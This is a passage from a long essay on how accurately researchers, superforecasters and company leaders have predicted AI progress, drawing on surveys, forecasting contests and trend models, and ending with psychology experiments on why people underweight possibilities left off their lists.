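Large models were attracting most of the attention, and researchers may have mistaken that for agreement. Someone who now remembers that half the field believed in scaling in 2022 may be accurately remembering what people said about the field, but only about one researcher in six held that belief. Such mistakes can also affect research, because people choose topics partly by what they think their colleagues value.

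Many AI researchers still doubted scaling after ChatGPT's release. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The NLP survey was about language problems, while the AAAI survey three years later was about general intelligence, a much more demanding goal. Researchers could therefore have become far more impressed with scaling in between and still given the pessimistic answer both times. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models had just arrived in early 2025, and one respondent might have counted their extra training as a current approach while another considered it a new one. Unless people agree on what the phrase covers, they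 might still disagree about who was right even after AGI arrives.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable in the same sense. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compared them with those from 2022. The table gives the years by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each outcome.

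| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers invented the transformer, published the scaling laws and built GPT-3. Over those six years, the date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year. It moved by 13 years over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Most researchers seem to have reacted more to products they could try than to the earlier measurements. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the new respondents may account for some of the change, although the answers about catastrophic risk stayed much the same.

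Researchers' forecasts for particular language tasks did change sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The same paper puts the 2016 estimate at 2059 and suggests that transformers may explain the change. The size of the shift is uncertain, because Grace's own team had calculated 2049 from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) adds that the 2019 team reworded many questions, so much of its data is not directly comparable. By 2023, according to AI Impacts, the forecast for bestselling fiction was about 2030.

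The predicted dates for some of the milestones have since passed. *Language models surprised us*, an article on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, but found a pattern in the errors. Language and programming advanced faster than expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. For example, researchers had expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

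The 2022 forecasts were worse. Respondents expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such tasks within months of the survey.

In 2016, researchers were too pessimistic mainly about tasks for which huge amounts of text and code were available to train on. This suggests that they underestimated what training on such data could achieve, rather than AI in general. Correcting their forecasts by shortening every estimate by the same factor would have made the robotics forecasts worse.

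### Thirty years in twenty-one months

Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat reported that they expected this to take 27 years, longer than any other task it listed. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish.

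AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in the survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median estimate for such a problem as about 2054. That was about four years later than in the previous survey, even though reasoning models had appeared in between.

In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it had become clear around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

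A median of 2054 still allows some chance of arrival by 2026. If a forecaster gives the event the same chance each year until it happens, a median about 30 years away implies a chance of 2.3% a year, or 4% over 21 months. Most people would expect the chance to start lower and rise as AI improves, so their figure would be below 4%. One such miss can't prove poor calibration, but this one came after several other milestones in language and programming were reached earlier than forecast, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation.

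Forecasts from outside the survey were little better. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave this kind of mathematical result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had seen models improve on hard problems with known answers, but thought there might be a wide gap between solving those and coming up with new ideas. Cremer's interviews recorded similar doubts about abstraction. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

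As with scaling in general, experts were aware of the outcome, because the AI Impacts survey had listed it. They also knew of the method, since reasoning models were already on sale when they answered, but they underestimated how fast it would improve.

### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines to be able to do every occupation came 69 years after the date for every task. The gap makes no sense if respondents took both questions literally, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the groups' opinions should not have differed much.

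*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date for full automation by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Many respondents may have had deployment in mind, but the survey's instructions were to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Another possible explanation is that respondents who were asked about occupations had to begin by estimating dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

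AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. Others were given fixed years and estimated the probability for each. Those given fixed years tended to predict later dates, though a consistent forecaster would give the same forecast either way.

Much larger effects are possible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked people about the risk of human extinction. Some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those of other participants. Grace doubts the effect would often be so large, since it has apparently turned up only once.

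The published dates also depend on calculations made after the survey. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to draw a curve through them and then combine everyone's curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people give a milestone a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of arriving by 2040. An analyst who averages the curves gets 50% and reports 2040 as the date for even odds. One who takes the median gets 40% and reports a later date.

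A shift of a year or two between surveys is therefore too small to interpret, but a shift of 13 years on nearly identical questions means more, because any distortion from the wording should affect both surveys similarly.

### Who answers

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. If 15% of people reply and 30% of them hold some opinion, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 4.5% to 89.5%. The extremes would require everyone who didn't reply to think alike, so whether opinion affected the decision to reply matters more than the response rate itself.

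Grace offers good evidence that self-selection had little effect on the results. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, most respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. AI Impacts also compared people who replied with people who did not. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. The bias that AI Impacts could measure therefore pushed the survey's forecast dates later.

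The selection problem is worse in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The overall response rate was 31%, but it ranged from 10% in the Greek association to 65% among people who had attended the AGI conferences. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its members were already committed to pursuing general AI. Its median date was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other groups, so overrepresenting enthusiasts made the forecast earlier here.

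### Whether researchers are forecasters

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers might forecast badly, because building AI systems and predicting their progress are different skills, and researchers get little practice at predicting. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a researcher who names a date in the 2050s may never find out whether it was right. Planned Obsolescence points out that few machine-learning researchers record predictions. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys spend about 15 minutes answering and get no reward later for accurate forecasts.

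Grace acknowledges that individual answers differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the answers are combined. Errors don't cancel out if everyone makes the same mistake, as happened with language and mathematics. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and doing more careful analysis wherever they suggest a problem.

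Some of the dates may reflect habit more than analysis. Müller and Bostrom mention that AI forecasts tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own respondents' median was about 27 years away. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines that could do every task in 24 years and machines that could solve a great mathematical problem in 27. But the 2016 survey doesn't fit the pattern, since its respondents expected machines that could do every task to take 45 years.

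A predicted date for a milestone combines separate guesses about loss, abilities and funding. NLP researchers may know a lot about the first two but no more than anyone else about funding. When their date is wrong, nobody can tell which guess caused the error.

A survey in 2019 could have asked separately what a model with a hundred times GPT-2's parameters would be able to do and how likely anyone was to build one by 2021. The release of GPT-3 would have answered both questions within a year. The forecasts would now show how much of the surprise was about what the model could do and how much was about someone paying to build it.

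## How forecasts of AI progress scored

In August 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared, the Berkeley machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI benchmark scores for each summer through 2025. By then, anyone who followed the field knew that larger models trained on more text did better. If experts had misjudged scaling only because the idea had not occurred to them, their forecasts should have been much more accurate from then on.

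### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. They estimated the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. The other two tested vision.

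| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Labelling photographs altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The vision forecasts were nearly right, and one was slightly too high. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals.

Forecasters had reason to expect slow progress on MATH. The best score in 2021 was about 7%, and, according to Planned Obsolescence, the benchmark's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. They concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, later reached 50%. It wrote out its working and took a majority vote among many attempts.

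Google published Minerva one day before the deadline. If it had published two days later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly optimistic. A single year's score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, although in this case the error would have shown up a year later.

The prizes were also small, at about $20 per person per question, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. To check for this, Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50% by then, but Minerva reached 50% in 2022. Steinhardt's own expectations had also been too low. In 2021 he was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025, and he suspected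 that most of his colleagues would have expected even lower scores than he did.

Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best systems reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so both results were near the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

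Two good forecasts are too few to establish calibration, but they show that people could learn from a large miss. Not everyone did, even among people answering the same question for money.

### Experts and superforecasters

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent record in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. The participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then revised their forecasts.

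The organisers have since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
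| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four misses are not independent, though, because a better language model improves all of the results.

Some superforecasters may have been out of date. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt suspects the experts did better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time.

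Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

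The typical participant also failed to beat two mechanical rules. One predicted no change, and the other used trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured curve without specifying what will keep it going. According to the Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks, and it may be close to the habit that serves superforecasters well in politics, where things usually stay the same.

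The experts and the superforecasters both thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between about $100 million and $180 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. According to a reader of the Planned Obsolescence article who checked the tournament's full report, the experts started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, which made them less accurate.

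### The panel of 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes the Institute's next project, a monthly survey of a similar mix of people: computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and the general public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the August and September 2025 round, when reasoning models had been on sale for about a year.

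Todd, who joined the panel that August, compared its forecasts with results up to October 2026. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. The time horizon used here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
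| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

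Todd found that experts underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. His own best forecast, a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, still looked about right in October. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

Another group did much better on FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test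 of fixing real software (88% forecast, 81% actual). It was too low for OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60%, 73%), and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62%, 82%).

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew nearly fivefold.

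In this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Following the benchmarks closely probably helped more than any general view of AI's future. Among the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some who guessed too low had ignored the existing trend and relied on a sense that the problems were hard.

### A forecast that aged in weeks

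Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, had followed the benchmarks about as closely as anyone and had come third in the AI Digest's survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the length of the longest software task that the best model would be able to complete half the time at the end of the year. METR, which tests AI systems and now employs Cotra, had put the record at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent progress looked somewhat faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

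In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

The 12-hour estimate is too uncertain to support that conclusion on its own, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubled every six months for the rest of the year, it would multiply by about 3.2. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 38 hours, just inside Cotra's range, while 5.3 hours would grow to 17 and 66 hours to 209. The measurement is therefore compatible with Cotra's forecast being about right or nearly nine times too low.

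Results on individual tasks gave Cotra better evidence. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks in its collection would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Agents had also followed very precise instructions to write a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months.

In January she had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By mid-year AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, and she decided this forecast had failed too. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) concedes that the case was less clear on closer inspection than she had assumed.

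### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's best-known forecast is much older. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, she assumed that scaling would work and asked when there would be enough compute to train an AI that could transform the economy. She estimated the computation needed using several biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computing done by a human brain and all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. By her estimates, it would reach the required level in the 2050s.

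In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's inputs using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, which is impressive because most participants in the Persuasion Tournament misjudged the spending two years after her. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the true figure was about 3.

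A small difference in the yearly growth rate matters a great deal when the total growth needed is large. If effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, this takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to 13, so the error in that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Cotra relied mainly on a single study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of how much compute it took to match AlexNet's 2012 performance at labelling photographs. The requirement had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody had built. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one,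 where researchers have already made most of the available improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one bad number explains the error. It argues that the estimates of required computation had no real connection to AI, and that Cotra left out the gains from reasoning models. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it was worth about two years of progress and did not change the long-run outlook.

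A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, some other input would have been lower. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because there was only one usable study. The reader pointed out that when Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her model could evidently be adjusted in more ways than Alexander allowed, but that doesn't show that anyone adjusted it to reach a comfortable answer.

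Nobody can score Cotra's forecast date until such an AI exists, but observers can already score the inputs to her forecast. She was right about the route and the spending, but wrong about how quickly researchers would improve the methods that make scaling cheaper.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, progress forecast to take twelve months takes about eighteen. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%.

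The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, four months before OpenAI reached that valuation, and that China would pool its AI projects by the middle of 2026, which apparently didn't happen. Revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted in 2025 and far higher in 2026. The overall grade depends on the method of averaging. Grading by category gave 58% to 66% in February, while grading each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so one would expect actual progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario.

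Company leaders were more often too optimistic. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk had said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had said agents would join the workforce that year. The website picks the most prominent predictions, so its score doesn't show how accurate leaders are in general. Todd judges them more kindly and thinks anyone who read "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have done pretty well.

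The fourth miss dates from 2016, when the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This growth shows that his career advice was wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how well programs read scans, since hospitals may keep radiologists for many other reasons.

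Forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have been the most consistently overoptimistic. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were too hopeful about robotics, and Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a taxi service in June 2025, in one city, with a few cars and a safety monitor in each. A self-driving car has to handle rare situations correctly almost every time, and examples of those situations are scarce.

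As in the surveys, forecasters underestimated AI most in language, mathematics and programming. Their overestimates were mostly about physical machines, institutions and how quickly people would change the way they work. Forecasters also underestimated revenue. This doesn't fit the pattern well, because customers have to adopt a product before they pay for it.

### Why the misses leaned the same way

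Progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old and new paces, which he says partly explains his slow forecasts. Cotra's 24-hour forecast came from a similar compromise.

Such a compromise is often sensible. Suppose a capability used to double every eight months and has lately doubled every four. Over the next year it will grow 2.8 times on the old trend and eight times on the new one. Someone who can't tell which trend will hold can reasonably forecast a figure in between. If the new trend holds, a whole panel that reasoned this way will forecast too low, even if no one was careless. The compromise becomes harder to justify the longer the faster trend continues.

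Another mistake was to extrapolate benchmark scores in a straight line. Todd had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Since scores can't exceed 100%, steady progress is better modelled as multiplying the odds of a right answer. If the odds double every half-year, a model that starts at 2% will score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% over the next three years. After the first year, a forecaster who expects the latest gain of just under four points to repeat every half-year will predict about 22% for the end of the third year instead of 57%.

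This mistake is easy to fix, and Todd says he had corrected both it and his assumption about the trend by the end of 2025. But forecasters can also overcorrect. Some people whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

New techniques are harder to allow for. Training models to reason caused much of the acceleration in 2024, and no trend extrapolated in 2022 could have included it. This is a fair defence of the Persuasion Tournament's participants on the Olympiad question, but not of the 2025 panel, whose members could already use reasoning models when they answered.

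### Gaps in the measurements

Forecasters also lacked good measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers had disclosed too little to estimate the compute of 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026. METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight models. Forecasters who want to predict time horizons from compute therefore have only seven data points, clustered in time.

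The record also depends heavily on METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%) in Costa's sample. If the programme's tasks suit the way companies train their models, most of the evidence will be wrong in the same direction.

Replacing a test can change the apparent speed of progress. METR revised its tasks, and seven models were tested on both versions. Costa found that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend that doubled every six months on the old tasks would seem to double every five months on the new ones. With so few models, the true difference could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large. The revision might explain a small part of the recent acceleration, but it can't explain the rise in FrontierMath scores from 40% to 94% in nine months.

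### What the later errors say about the earlier ones

Expert panels' forecasts were still too low in 2025, even though everybody had thought of scaling by then. Forecasts had improved only for a few attentive people over short periods. Experts can evidently know about a method and still be badly surprised by how far it goes. This doesn't prove that the researchers of 1995 made the same mistake.

A subtler version of the "not thought of" explanation is still possible, in which forecasters know the general approach but overlook particular improvements to it. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 allows a rough test, because he had published a list of ways MATH scores might rise. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he guesses where 18 of the 19 points of improvement came from. He attributes 5 points to a bigger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, 2 to more training data, and 8 to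 training the model on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. He subtracts a point because the new model had a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text.

Steinhardt had forgotten that bigger models usually get more data too, which accounted for 2 points of the improvement. He had expected better step-by-step reasoning, but probably from changes in how people used a model, not in how they trained it. If that also counts as an oversight, the total is 10 points. By his rough figures, between a ninth and a little over half of the improvement came from things he had not fully anticipated.

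Reserving some probability for unlisted improvements would therefore have helped a forecaster like Steinhardt, who already had the main causes about right, but it would have helped the Hypermind forecasters in 2021 much less. If they had reserved 10% for an entirely unknown way of solving mathematics problems, their median forecast for MATH would hardly have moved from 13%. The system that scored 50% was also a large language model, a kind of system they already knew about.

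## Experiments on the possibilities people leave out

It is hard to tell from the history of AI how often experts leave a possibility off their list, because nobody has a complete list to compare with theirs. Psychologists avoided this problem by choosing more ordinary questions, such as why a car won't start.

### The car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method. College students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated how many of every 100 delays each one caused. One group saw six kinds of fault plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone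 that the named faults probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

| Cause | Full list (93 students) | First short list (29) | Second short list (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not listed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not listed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not listed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not listed | 7.3% |
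| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Students with the first short list should have moved the share of the three missing faults into "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%. They gave it 14.0% and spread most of the rest over the faults they could see. With the second short list, the figure should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. In a follow-up study, people with a short list also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

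The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Judging by the 13 who saw the full list, the 16 who saw the first short list should have given 44.1% to "all other problems", but they gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. With so few mechanics, the difference might be chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about a subject were also less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough.

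One weakness of the design is that it compares one group's opinions with another's rather than with repair records, so it shows that the answers depended on the list but not which were closest to the truth.

It is also unclear why people gave the last category so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a bad connection in the starting system as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes (credibility). Only the first is a failure of imagination. The third is often sensible, since a diagram of car faults would not normally leave out something as important as the ignition. But a forecaster who reads an expert's list of research routes is in much the same position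 as those students, and may trust it for the same reason.

### How complete people think their lists are

Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, complained in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983) that decision theory usually starts from problems whose possible actions and outcomes somebody has already listed. He thought there was little point in choosing perfectly from a bad list. In his experiments, he asked people to write the list themselves.

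Unlike the car experiment, much of the work used a task with known answers. Participants saw some of the courses a hypothetical student had taken and had to work out what the student's main subject might be. The university's 166,858 enrolment records supplied the true probabilities. Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) report in *Hypothesis Generation* that when people judged a few named subjects against "all other" subjects, they nearly always overestimated the probability of the named ones.

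Gettys and colleagues suspected that people underrated the last category because they couldn't think what was in it. To test this, they asked some participants to write down more subjects before estimating, and showed others a few examples. Neither step added evidence about the student, but both made the estimates less excessive, which at least partly supports the first of the three explanations. People who wrote their own list overrated that list more than people who received one from the experimenters overrated theirs, perhaps because they had already listed most of the subjects they could think of.

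Thomas Mehle, a member of the group, described car faults to expert mechanics and to undergraduates who said they knew something about cars, and asked them for possible causes. The mechanics suggested an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. Together, the participants suggested 17.8 different causes per problem, and Mehle estimated that 21.5 were logically possible. A typical person thought of about a sixth of the possible causes, though some of the others may have been too unlikely to matter.

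Mehle also asked people how likely it was that their own list included the true cause. If one person is 80% sure that the fault is one of three causes, and another is 80% sure that it is one of three different causes, they can't both be right. When Mehle assigned everyone's probabilities to the combined list, they added up to 5.04, although the total can't exceed 1. Experts and novices were similarly overconfident. Gettys and colleagues described people who were overconfident about their lists as "fat and happy".

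Another experiment tested how an existing idea affects the search for new ones. Participants tried to identify a place that has unusual smells, opens only during business hours and is somewhere most people stay only briefly. Those told that a bakery would fit tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops, while those told that a dump would fit tended to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. The bias practically disappeared among people who found a place that fitted the clues "for another reason". Anyone who joins a research field also starts with its currently favoured idea, and may look for alternatives mainly among similar ideas.

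Some remedies worked better than others. In the task with students' courses, one person's list had a 34% chance of including the true subject. The chance rose to 43% when four people discussed the problem, and to 54% when the experimenters combined the separate lists of four people who had never met. The groups evidently lost some ideas by talking. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* describes research in which substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions that students proposed for a realistic problem.

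A computer that suggested further subjects raised the chance that a list included the true subject from 48% to 57% for students, and from 51% to 60% for professional curriculum advisers. A list of every subject with at least a 2% chance would have included the true subject 89% of the time, so even the advisers left out a good deal when they had the computer's suggestions.

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

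The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

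s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

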